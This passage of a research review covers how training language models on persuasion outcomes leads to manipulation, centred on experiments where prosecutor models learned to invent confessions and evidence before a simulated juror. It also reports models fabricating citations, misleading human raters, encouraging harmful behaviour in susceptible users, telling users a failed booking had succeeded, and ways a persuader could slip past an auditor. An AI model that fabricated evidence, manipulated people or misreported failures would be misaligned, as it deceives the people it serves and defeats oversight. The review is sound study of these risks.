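3. They used *identity preference optimization* (IPO) to favour arguments that had moved human readers further than others on the same claim.

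IPO learns from pairs of existing arguments. With w for the argument that moved readers more, l for the other, x for the claim, π for the model under training and π₀ for the model before this stage, the training minimises the average of

(log[π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − log[π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)] − 1/(2τ))²

The first two terms measure how far the model has shifted its preference towards the better argument, and τ sets the target for that shift. With τ = 0.5, the model reaches the target when the ratio of the better argument's probability to the other's is about 2.7 times its original value. The loss increases again if the model moves past the target.

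| Text | Average change in agreement, on the study's scale |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
| After conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| After persuasion training | 0.178 |
| After IPO | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Persuasion training clearly improved on conspiracy training alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. IPO added 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This appears to contradict Han and colleagues, who gained little from supervised fine-tuning and much more from reinforcement learning, but the two studies used the methods differently. Han's fine-tuning examples came from the untrained model itself, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues used arguments from outside, which gave their model something new to imitate. Their IPO stage reused the same collection, so the model never learned from reactions to arguments it had written. They also chose the settings for each stage by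 having another model check whether the output was coherent, so the tuning did not favour persuasiveness. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a model trained by reinforcement learning against a live listener would persuade people.

GPT-4's failure to beat a neutral text is surprising, since it had a persuasive prompt and the same personal details as the other models. But for readers with a middling initial opinion, a follow-up regression puts GPT-4 0.127 above neutral text and IPO 0.121 below the previous stage, although the averages in both pairs are almost equal. The benefit of persuasion training is about the same in both analyses, so that result is more reliable than the other two. The study was not preregistered. It measured opinions immediately after each text, so it cannot show whether the changes lasted.

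In a *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of such training on a far larger scale, with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Dalmiere and colleagues, who credit the work to a different team, describe the method as *best-of sampling*. A model fine-tuned for persuasion writes several candidate replies, and a second model, trained with reinforcement learning, judges which is best.

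Suppose four candidate replies would move a listener by 2, 4, 4 and 10 points. A random choice would move the listener by 5 points on average, while a perfect judge would always choose the reply worth 10. Selection does not change the persuader's parameters, but it shares a risk with training. If the judge overrates a certain kind of reply, the system will send that kind more often, whatever its effect on people.

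According to Cheng and You's summary, Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments indicate that the persuasive power of current AI comes more from training after the initial phase, and from prompting, than from personalisation or larger models. A developer may therefore not need the largest model or personal data about the audience to build an effective persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that greater persuasiveness came with lower factual accuracy. (The link between persuasion and falsehood is the subject of "How rewarding persuasion produces manipulative argument".)

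### Trust in an adviser that is wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people resist a persuader that keeps misleading them. The persuader was GPT-4.5, prompted to argue for assigned answers but not specially trained in persuasion.

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with the model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the student gave a new answer and then learned the correct one. The fifth conversation was about a question the student had been unsure of, and the model always argued against the student's original answer.

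The model won over 95% of students in the group it had always helped, 80% in the mixed group and 61% in the group it had always misled. Students would sometimes have switched anyway, so the researchers estimated a chance rate of

(1 − c) / 2

where c is the student's initial confidence, from 0 to 1. A student who is certain never switches by chance, and one with no idea does so half the time. On these questions the average was about 40%, so even four wrong answers in a row left the model more persuasive than chance.

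The misled students had noticed the errors. They rated how often the model said incorrect things at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.0 from the students it had helped. They were much less able to tell why it was wrong, and rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely.

The model was also no less persuasive when it argued for a false answer. It succeeded in 82% of the final conversations where it did so and in 76% of those where it argued for the true one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jones and colleagues note that similar studies, including Hackenburg's, usually find changes in agreement of around ten percentage points, compared with an average of 33 in this experiment. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. In the fourth conversation, on a question the students had been confident about, the consistently wrong model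 changed only 35% of the answers it disputed.

Students in this experiment could learn from the model's record because they saw the right answer each time. In further experiments, Jones and colleagues withheld the answer. Across all four experiments, they report that people who got feedback followed a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time, so a record of bad advice gave them no protection. People usually ask for advice on matters they cannot check themselves, so getting advice without feedback is the more common situation.

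In the last experiment, participants followed advice from GPT-4.5 more often than advice from human advisers (83% versus 65%). GPT-4.5 achieved this with a prompt alone, so training a persuader could count as an added risk to people only if the trained model did better.

In the experiments, each student met the same adviser five times, and when there was feedback, the adviser's past errors reduced its influence. In training, ToMAP's persuadee and the characters in PersuArena have only one conversation with their persuader and get no feedback on whether its claims were true, so past errors don't reduce its influence.

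## How rewarding persuasion produces manipulative argument

An outcome-only reward does not depend on truth, but training on it need not produce more falsehoods, because true arguments might work better. Whether it does is hard to settle on open topics such as the minimum wage, because someone would have to fact-check every statistic. Wei and colleagues made checking much easier by training persuaders that could use only evidence from a short list.

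### Trials with a fixed record

The cases come from the Old Bailey, the London criminal court whose records Cheng, Shen and colleagues also used to simulate courts. The collection has 1,221 usable cases from 1674 to 1913, each with a summary of the charge and a numbered list of evidence, such as what a constable found or a witness remembered. The persuader plays the prosecutor and sees the whole list, including items that help the defendant. The persuadee plays a juror who sees only the summary and what the prosecutor says.

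The prosecutor speaks three times. After each speech, the juror replies and states the probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × format score

where μ₀ is the juror's belief at the start and μ₃ its belief after the third speech. The format score only encourages the persuader to separate its private plan from its argument, so everything else depends on the *belief shift*, μ₃ − μ₀.

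Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with its parameters fixed, served as two kinds of juror. The neutral juror starts at 0.5, while the stubborn juror starts at 0.1 and is instructed to discount weak evidence and require overwhelming, corroborated proof. The persuaders were the smaller Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, trained with GRPO for 100 steps on 1,121 cases and tested on the other 100.

Two instructions affect how to read the results. The prosecutor's prompt tells it to be honest about what it presents, but the reward does not depend on whether it complies. The juror's prompt warns that the prosecutor may leave evidence out, but says that any evidence it reveals is always true. That assurance comes from the theory of Bayesian persuasion, in which the persuader cannot lie. In this experiment the persuader can lie, and the juror is told to believe it. The experiment therefore shows clearly what an outcome-only reward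 encourages when lying works, but not how often a suspicious listener would believe the lies.

### Counting fabricated claims

Because the record is fixed, a fabricated claim can be defined simply as a specific fact that the prosecutor presents as part of the case but that appears in neither the numbered evidence nor the summary. A second copy of the juror's model audits the prosecutor's speeches against the evidence list and extracts every invented person, object, document, date or number.

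The auditor excludes unjustified inferences, remarks that some evidence is missing, distorted versions of real items, and doubtful cases. It counts each invented fact separately, even when several concern the same object. An invented letter could add one claim for its existence and another for its date, so six fabricated claims may involve fewer than six pieces of false evidence.

The auditor also checks for 42 tactics, of which the researchers class 31 as aligned and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned tactics form two groups:

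- *Distortive* tactics are false information, misrepresentation of real evidence, false promises and rumours.
- *Coercive* tactics include threats, speaking with the court's authority, misstating the burden of proof, and *belief coercion*, which means dictating the probability or verdict that the juror should reach.

This classification is debatable. Prosecutors routinely tell juries which verdict to reach, so some belief coercion would be normal in a real court. The tactics classed as aligned include appeals to guilt and fear, time pressure, and exploiting confirmation bias, some of which El-Sayed and colleagues would probably call manipulative. The count of fabricated claims is a firmer measure because it depends less on where one draws the line between persuasion and pressure.

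Doctoral students in computer science reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 conversations and agreed with 95% of them (kappa 0.81). For the six most common misaligned tactics, they agreed with 91% (kappa 0.78). However, the conversations came only from untrained persuaders and persuaders trained with a penalty for misaligned tactics, and none came from the persuaders that fabricated most. The agreement figures also cover only whether a tactic appeared, not how many false claims a speech contained.

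### What the training changed

Training on belief change alone made both persuaders very successful against the stubborn juror.

| Measure, with the stubborn juror | Before training | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift, Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Belief shift, Qwen3-8B | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Fabricated claims per trial | about 1 | more than 6 |

The juror started at 0.1, so an average shift of 0.86, out of a possible 0.9, left it 96% sure of the defendant's guilt on average. By that point, nearly every trial argued by the four-billion-parameter persuader contained at least one fabricated claim. When the same model trained against the neutral juror, 73% of its trials did.

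False information, misrepresentation and belief coercion increased the most. The number of different misaligned tactics in each trial rose by more than 25%, much less than the rise in fabrications, so the persuaders mainly used a few tactics more heavily. A larger, 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. The KL penalty did not prevent these increases, although its coefficient of 0.01 was ten times ToMAP's.

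One trial shows how a juror that is hard to persuade can lead a persuader to present false evidence. George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a bag of clothes from a sailor they had invited home. In its first speech, the trained four-billion-parameter persuader relied mostly on the record, including a constable's testimony that he had found the clothes under a bed. The juror's belief rose from 0.10 to 0.45, but its explanation noted that there was still no eyewitness to the theft and no confession.

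In its next speech, the persuader described two items that were not in the evidence. The first was a written confession in Gutteridge's handwriting, which read, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." The second was surveillance video from the public house where the men had met, although no trial in the collection took place after 1913.

The persuader had in effect learned from the juror's objection what to invent. Responding to objections is normally a strength in a persuader, but when nothing in the trial record answers a juror's doubt, a dishonest prosecutor can invent the missing evidence, instead of arguing only from the evidence already given as an honest one must. A stubborn juror raises more of these doubts, which may be why the persuader fabricated more against it. Having the juror give only a probability, without explanations, would test this.

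The trained eight-billion-parameter persuader kept fabricating evidence when it had almost won. In a forgery trial, the juror's belief was 0.92 before the last speech, so the persuader could gain at most 0.08 more reward. It then invented a forensic document examiner, bank records and a confession under oath, and numbered them 12 to 14 as if they were the next items on the evidence list.

### The spread to house sales and nutrition

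The behaviour carried over to two tasks that the persuaders had not trained on. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, using information about up to five features, such as whether it has a garage and whether it is quiet. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient who wants more energy, using up to five statements, such as the true statement that regular exercise boosts energy and the false one that herbal tea does.

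Both persuaders fabricated substantially more in these tasks after training as prosecutors, and the eight-billion-parameter model's count more than doubled. This suggests that they had learned something more general than how to invent courtroom evidence. However, both tasks are simple and, like the trials, give the persuader a short list of facts and a goal. The nutrition task also has only 28 versions, all built from the same five statements.

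### Which tactics went with belief change

Fabrication might have increased because only dishonest tactics swayed the juror, or because honest tactics also worked and the reward did not distinguish between the two. To find out, Wei and colleagues had the two models produce 8,800 conversations with the stubborn juror, using 44 prompts on the 100 test cases. Forty-two prompts each told the persuader to use a single tactic, one was the ordinary prompt, and one listed all the permitted and forbidden tactics.

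Simply comparing conversations with and without a tactic could be misleading. If persuaders fabricated mostly in weak cases, where the juror tends to stay doubtful, fabrication would look less effective than it was. The researchers therefore removed the average effect of each case, and of each combination of model and prompt, before calculating

rₖ = correlation between x̃ₖ and ỹ

where xₖ is 1 if tactic k appears in the conversation and 0 if it does not, y is the juror's final belief, and the tildes mark what remains after the averages have been removed. Suppose the juror usually ends at 0.3 in a weak case and 0.7 in a strong one. A final belief of 0.5 in the weak case then counts the same as 0.9 in the strong case, since each is 0.2 above normal.

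The three tactics that training had increased most were also among those most strongly linked to belief change. But logical appeal and several other honest tactics were positively linked to it too, as was *anchoring*, in which the persuader makes an early point that serves as a reference for later ones. Honest argument worked on this juror, and a persuader could have improved by getting better at it.

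Wei and colleagues conclude that the reward let training favour whichever effective tactics were easiest to discover. The way GRPO compares attempts may help explain why fabrication was one of them. A tactic that appears in every attempt at a case cannot explain why one attempt did better than another. A prosecutor probably reasons from the evidence in almost every attempt, but an untrained persuader invents evidence only in some. If the attempts with invented evidence do better, GRPO can reinforce that difference.

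The correlations do not prove that a tactic caused the juror to change its mind. For belief coercion, the juror's change of mind may partly have led the persuader to use the tactic. In the forgery trial, the persuader declared a 98% probability of guilt after the juror had already reached 92%. The auditor records only whether a tactic appeared somewhere in the conversation, so its records do not distinguish a confident statement made after the juror changed its mind from one that caused the change.

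### Lying and failing to recognise a falsehood

When a persuader presents false evidence, Wei and colleagues call it *deception* if the persuader recognises that the record does not support the claim, and *hallucination* if it does not recognise this. The difference affects what might prevent the claim, because an instruction to be honest can do little to stop a model that mistakes its own inventions for evidence.

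To separate the two, the researchers collected fabricated claims that each model had made at the start of training, halfway through and at the end. They then asked the model, as it stood at each of those three stages, whether the claims were true. They asked in two ways:

1. In the *direct* test, the model saw the case summary and the evidence list, and judged the claim outside the conversation.
2. In the *in-role* test, the model saw the conversation up to the point just before the false claim. The judge then interrupted to ask whether the claim was true, and the prompt required a truthful answer for the court record.

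The error rate was the share of fabricated claims that the model accepted as true. It showed three patterns:

- Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, which suggests that the fabrications had become more blatant.
- Given the same claims, models from later in training made more errors.
- Models made more errors in the role of prosecutor than outside it.

The researchers conclude that fabrication comes from both deception and hallucination. A model that correctly rejects a false claim it made during a trial was at least able to recognise the falsehood, while a model that accepts the claim may have failed to recognise it.

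The test contained only false claims, however, so a model that had become readier to answer "true" would also have made more errors. Without true claims for comparison, the second pattern does not show that training made the model worse at telling true claims from false ones. The third pattern is ambiguous too. A prosecutor who admits to the judge that a claim is false weakens its own case, so some of the extra errors in that role could be further deception rather than hallucination. The extracted claims were also imperfect. One printed example is the statement that nobody reported seeing a phantom on a certain night, although the auditor's rules exclude statements about missing evidence.

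The persuaders' private plans are suggestive but inconclusive. In the forgery trial, the persuader's plan first describes the kinds of evidence that would remove the juror's last doubts, such as testimony from someone who saw the forgery take place, and then proposes to present such evidence. The persuader appears to be inventing evidence to address those doubts, but it never acknowledges in the plan that the evidence does not exist.

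### Competition for customers, voters and readers

The Old Bailey trials are an extreme case because the juror is told to trust the prosecutor. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies a milder pressure, in which messages compete for an audience. A model writes a sales pitch from a real product description, a campaign statement from a candidate's biography, or a social media post from a news article. As in the trials, the message can be checked against its source text for added falsehoods.

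The model wrote two messages from each source, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Both methods make the model write more messages like the ones the audience chose, though neither is reinforcement learning in the sense of PPO or GRPO.

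The table shows how often another model, GPT-4o, found each kind of problem before training and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen3-8B, before | After | Llama 3.1-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
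| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The changes are much smaller than those in the trials. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's social media posts. On the same task, Llama's disinformation rate fell by more than a quarter while its posts became more popular with the audience.

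Some of the falsehoods were minor. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. A post about a bombing in Quetta gave the death toll as 80, but the figure in the article was at least 78. A reader would have no reason to doubt either detail, and a casual review could easily miss such errors.

The link between falsehood and success is also weaker than the results first suggest. The trained Qwen's sales pitches won only about 50.5% of contests against the untrained model's, yet misrepresentation increased. Human readers preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which is good evidence that training made them more appealing. But misrepresentation had risen by only about a third of a percentage point, far too little to explain most of that preference. Training probably improved the pitches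 in other ways and made them slightly less accurate as a side effect.

### Invented sources and human evaluators

A persuader arguing on an open topic has no evidence list to add to, but it can invent a source. Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*, trained persuaders to argue for false answers, and the persuaders began to make up citations. The task itself encouraged this, because a false answer has little genuine evidence in its favour. The Old Bailey result is more worrying for a persuader whose cause is legitimate, because the prosecutors in those trials invented evidence even though they had real evidence to use.

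Models also invent citations without any training to persuade. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models at several stages of development 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in base models, which have learned only to continue text, and 56.7% in models further trained as assistants. Asking the assistants for citations sharply increased fabrication, and increased it more than asking for a longer answer did.

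Naboulsi also built a scoring model that saw only superficial features of the citations, such as how many there were, and not whether they existed. It preferred the assistants' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. An evaluator that does not look up sources would therefore tend to reward invented ones. Even so, the study's answer to the question in its title is "possibly, but not proven". An assistant may simply be following the instruction to supply citations, and only an experiment that changed the reward during training could show that the reward was responsible. Wei and colleagues come closer to that experiment, because they observed the same models before and after training on a known reward. (They also changed the reward, with effects described under "Reducing manipulative argument".)

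Human evaluators may be open to the same kind of exploitation. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common practice of rewarding a model for answers that people are likely to approve. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. Training hardly improved the model's accuracy. But when the reward came from judgments on the same kind of task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

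The model also invented supporting evidence before training, but Wen and colleagues found that people often noticed because the evidence was irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. In one case, it persuaded an evaluator to accept a wrong answer with made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research.

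In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code for Wen's experiments and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The figures from Wen's experiments are therefore not reliable evidence of how strongly ordinary training encourages models to mislead people, though Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to do so.

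### Singling out susceptible people

A persuader can gain from manipulating only some people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on simulated users' positive and negative ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, users discussed personal problems, such as a temptation to use drugs. Most rated sound advice highly, but a minority preferred a chatbot that encouraged what they already wanted to do.

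Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A simplified calculation shows why the reward favours this. Suppose ordinary users give a reward of 1 for sound advice and 0 for encouragement, and susceptible users do the opposite. Always giving sound advice earns an average of 0.98, and always encouraging people earns 0.02. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it rewards earns 1, which is only 0.02 more than it would earn by always giving sound advice.

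The model identified susceptible users from character descriptions in the prompt, such as a hint that they depended heavily on the chatbot. The effect persisted even when the description did not call them gullible. In a persuasion system, an opponent model could supply similar clues. For example, an accurate version of Zeng et al.'s personality estimate could help a persuader find people who give in to guilt.

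Such behaviour is hard to detect with general tests. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxic language were the same as before. Those tests seldom include the cues that trigger the behaviour, and an average over all users would hide harm to a few.

In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. Users tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. As in the trials, the reward depended on what the listener believed, and the listener had no way to check whether it was true.

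The experiments show that a small minority of users who reward harmful behaviour can be enough for a model to learn it, provided that the model can recognise them. They do not show how many real users would respond this way, because Williams and colleagues designed these users to do so, and they acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic.

Some of this behaviour exists before any such training. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight widely used models as persuaders, without special training. The models adapted and intensified unethical tactics when they had information about the persuadee's weaknesses, even if the goal was harmless. They also used more of these tactics when the scenario put the persuader under pressure or gave it something to gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the harmful tasks but relied heavily on unethical tactics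 in those it accepted, so a model's willingness to refuse doesn't reliably predict how ethically it will argue.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model already shows sometimes. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that an ordinary chat model will try manipulation often enough for an outcome-only reward to reinforce it.

### Logical style and factual accuracy

Han and colleagues found that ToMAP argues in a more logical style than the untrained model. This seems to be evidence against the claim that rewarding persuasion produces manipulative argument, although their tactic labels do not record whether an argument is true.

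One of Wei and colleagues' trials shows that an argument's style can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Samuel Harvey, a horse dealer, was accused of assaulting an attorney, James Tawney, in November 1849. The prompt given to the persuader listed forbidden tactics. The persuader's private plan for the last speech listed "Evidence-based Persuasion" as the first tactic, followed by framing and logical appeal, and included a commitment to make no false claims.

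The speech then presented a letter from Tawney's secretary, dated two days before the assault, as proof that Harvey had threatened him. It claimed that somebody had checked the letter against the original estate records, but the letter does not appear in the evidence. As quoted in the speech, the letter warns Harvey about his own behaviour and is not a threat from him. A system that labelled tactics could reasonably have marked the speech as logical, evidence-based and supported by a neutral witness.

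The plan is no more reliable as a guide to honesty than the speech. Similarly, Williams and colleagues found that their chatbot, in its private reasoning, nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They call this *motivated reasoning* induced by reinforcement learning. Such plans could also have influenced ToMAP's tactic labels, because GPT-4o based the labels partly on the plans.

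ToMAP may still fabricate less than the trained prosecutors do. Its persuadee has some information about topics such as the minimum wage, so it can object to a doubtful figure, and it is instructed to consider the quality of the arguments. The juror had no information about Gutteridge's handwriting and was instructed to believe whatever evidence it was given. ToMAP's arguments also have less room for invented detail, because they are at most 200 tokens long, while a prosecutor's speech is about 500 words.

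There are still reasons to expect some loss of accuracy, including Cheng and You's example about melting ice and Hackenburg and colleagues' results with people. Fact-checking ToMAP's arguments on the same topics before and after training would show whether they became more accurate as well as more logical.

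## Reducing manipulative argument

Rewarding only belief change had taught the prosecutors in the Old Bailey trials to invent evidence. Wei and colleagues tested several remedies, which changed the persuader's instructions, the examples it learned from, its reward, or its ability to recognise a fabrication. They tried each remedy on the same 100 test trials with the stubborn juror, measuring both how far the juror's belief rose and how many of the 11 misaligned tactics appeared per trial. The second measure counts each tactic once per trial, so six invented facts score the same as one.

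### Instructions and honest examples

The simplest remedy was a longer prompt. It defined every tactic on the auditor's list, forbade the misaligned ones, and told the prosecutor not to invent evidence, dictate the verdict or misstate the burden of proof.

Wei and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the persuader on honest examples before reinforcement learning began. They set aside 200 training cases, had a model argue them, and kept only the conversations in which the auditor found no misaligned tactic, which left 614 examples. The examples came from the persuader's own starting model in one version and from the stronger GPT-5.4-mini in another. The table shows how much each remedy reduced the number of misaligned tactics per trial before any reinforcement learning.

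| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Long prompt | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Long prompt and the model's own examples | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Long prompt and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | 45.1% | 16.4% |

These improvements wore off once the persuaders trained on belief change. Within 100 steps they had returned to misaligned tactics, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still used fewer than ordinary persuaders at the same stage.

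We would expect this result from the reward. The examples made honest argument more likely at the start of training, but an attempt that invented evidence earned more than an honest one if it moved the juror further, so training reinforced it. The KL penalty was evidently too weak to keep the model close to its honest starting point.

### A penalty for misaligned tactics

A more direct remedy is to change the reward. After each training conversation, the auditor checked for the 11 misaligned tactics, and the persuader lost 0.3 for each one it had used:

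r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of misaligned tactics

Everything before the last term is the original reward. The persuaders kept the long prompt and trained for 200 steps.

| Persuader | Fall in misaligned tactics | Rise in belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no examples | 56.7% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, no examples | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.4-mini's examples | 72.1% | 31.0% |
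| Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.4-mini's examples | 60.5% | 48.5% |

Wei and colleagues do not say which starting figures these percentages refer to, but the models were clearly less persuasive with the penalty than without it. Without the penalty, 100 steps raised the smaller model's belief shift by about 76% and more than doubled the larger model's.

Adding examples to the penalty helped only when they came from the stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. Persuaders trained on their own honest conversations performed about the same as persuaders trained without examples. This is probably because a small model can already write everything in its own examples, whereas GPT-5.4-mini's may contain better honest arguments. With the penalty and GPT-5.4-mini's examples, the small persuaders reached a balance between persuasion and misaligned tactics comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. A 14-billion-parameter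 persuader showed a similar pattern.

In the case of George Ackerman and David Gutteridge, who were accused of stealing a sailor's clothes, an earlier persuader had invented a written confession and a surveillance video. The four-billion-parameter persuader trained with the penalty and GPT-5.4-mini's examples instead relied on the constable's testimony in its first two speeches. The constable testified that he had found the clothes under a bed, that both men had denied seeing the bag, and that they had falsely told him there was no other room on the floor. The juror's belief in their guilt rose from 0.10 to 0.35 and then to 0.82, which was enough for it to convict.

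However, those two speeches omitted Mrs Ackerman's testimony that she had put the bag on her own bed and did not know how it reached the back room. The penalty does not cover omissions, and selecting evidence is part of a prosecutor's job. Such selectivity would be harder to defend in a persuader that advised patients or customers.

### When a false claim still pays

Because the penalty is fixed, a misaligned tactic increases the reward only if it adds more than 0.3 to the juror's final belief. Suppose the real evidence in a weak case would leave the juror's belief at 0.3. Ignoring the format score, an honest prosecutor would receive a reward of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If a forged confession would raise the belief to 0.9, a dishonest prosecutor would receive 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the forgery would still increase the reward. In a strong case where honest argument would bring the belief to 0.75,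 a forgery could add at most 0.25, so it would lower the reward.

The penalty is therefore weakest where the evidence is weakest, which is also where the defendant is most likely to be innocent. With a penalty of 1, the persuader could not gain from any tactic that the auditor caught, because the juror's belief cannot rise by more than 1. But the persuader would also lose more reward whenever the auditor was wrong. If the auditor sometimes mistook a fair inference for a misrepresentation, the persuader might learn to avoid drawing inferences at all. Wei and colleagues report results only for a penalty of 0.3.

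The persuader also pays only once per tactic in each trial. After one invented fact, a second or a sixth costs nothing more.

### Why distortion outlasted coercion

The penalty reduced coercive tactics, such as dictating the verdict, more than distortive ones, such as false information. The same difference appeared when Wei and colleagues tested the persuaders on house sales and nutrition advice. They do not explain the difference, but it may result from the form of the penalty.

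A prosecutor can usually give up coercion without becoming much less persuasive. For example, deleting a sentence that declares guilt is now over 90% probable avoids a 0.3 penalty and leaves the rest of the speech intact. Deleting a forged confession weakens the case more, because it may be the juror's best reason to convict.

Invented facts are also difficult to eliminate completely. A persuader avoids the penalty for false information only if it writes three speeches of about 500 words each without inventing anything. Reducing the number of invented facts from six to one leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty does not steer training towards the attempt with fewer. A smaller penalty for each invented fact would reward gradual improvement, and the auditor already lists these facts individually. Wei and colleagues do not report trying this.

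A persuader may also fail to recognise some of the statements it has made up. In that case, it can learn from a penalty that something in the trial was wrong, but not which statement.

### Teaching the persuader to recognise fabrications

To address that last problem, Wei and colleagues trained the persuaders to tell true claims from false ones while they trained on belief change. The examples were of four kinds, with 481 of each:

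- invented claims extracted from the persuaders' own speeches, labelled false
- real items from the evidence list, labelled true
- real items with one detail changed, labelled false
- real items in different words, labelled true.

The last two kinds keep the model from using length to judge whether a statement is true. Invented claims averaged about 10 words and real items about 33, so a model trained on only the first two kinds could have learned to call short statements false.

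The training taught persuaders to identify fabricated claims almost perfectly, even when they were asked in the middle of a trial. But they still used almost as many misaligned tactics as persuaders without this training. The penalty reduced misaligned tactics without significantly improving recognition.

Wei and colleagues had attributed fabrication to both deception and hallucination. If the persuaders had fabricated mainly because they failed to recognise falsehoods, better recognition should have reduced their use of false information. It barely changed their conduct, so the reward alone seems to have been enough to sustain fabrication. By the paper's definitions, the training may simply have turned hallucination into deception.

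Recognizing false claims could still be useful when combined with a penalty, because a persuader that can identify its false claims can drop them and keep the true ones. Wei and colleagues do not report that combination.

### One model as juror, auditor and source of the penalty

The same model acts as the juror, checks for misaligned tactics during training and counts them in the final evaluation. A persuader trained with the penalty can therefore improve its score either by dropping a tactic or by using it in a form that the model overlooks. Either could produce the reported falls of 55% to 72% in the number of tactics counted.

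Imperfect auditing also weakens the penalty. If the auditor detects only half of a persuader's uses of false information, the expected penalty is 0.15, and a lie increases the persuader's expected reward whenever it raises the juror's belief by more than that.

The auditor's rules do not count doubtful cases of fabrication, and they permit appeals to guilt and fear. A persuader could therefore evade the auditor by keeping its inventions vague, or by replacing a forbidden kind of pressure with a permitted kind. There is no direct evidence that the persuaders did either, but the published checks might not reveal it.

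The doctoral students who reviewed the auditor's verdicts saw some conversations from persuaders trained with the penalty for 100 steps, but none from persuaders trained for 200. The reported falls in manipulative argument come from the step-200 persuaders, which had more time to learn manipulation that the auditor misses. The students also saw the auditor's verdicts before giving their own, which can encourage agreement.

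Wei and colleagues found similar trade-offs when they replaced the juror with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the results are less likely to depend on one juror's quirks. However, they don't describe a second auditor. A more direct test would be to have a different model, or people, count the fabricated claims in the speeches from step 200.

### Rewarding accurate beliefs

A reward can depend on whether the persuadee ends up with accurate beliefs, rather than on whether the persuader uses forbidden tactics. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train the seller in the house-viewing task, which Wei and colleagues later borrowed. The house has a garage and a basement, but it is small, has no backyard and is in a noisy neighbourhood.

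A language model estimates what the buyer believes about these five features before and after the conversation. With D for the total difference between the buyer's beliefs and the truth, and n for the number of messages from the seller, the measure is

belief misalignment = (D at the end − D at the start) / n

Suppose the buyer starts with one mistaken belief, that the neighbourhood is quiet. After four messages, the buyer also wrongly believes that the house is big and has a backyard. The score is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. If the seller had corrected the original mistake and caused no new ones, the score would have been (0 − 1) / 4 = −0.25.

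An incentive to keep this score low gives a seller a reason to volunteer unwelcome facts, which Wei's penalty does not. The measure can also detect when a seller creates a false impression without saying anything false. For example, a buyer who hears that a house has many bathrooms may assume that it also has many bedrooms. Abdulhai and colleagues mention this possibility, but kept the features independent in their experiments to simplify the task.

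To check the measure against people's judgments, they had 20 people rate how deceptive 60 dialogues were. The ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures. The second-best measure was how far the listener's beliefs had moved, whether toward the truth or away from it. Because it did nearly as well, the comparison only modestly supports the idea that people were judging distance from the truth.

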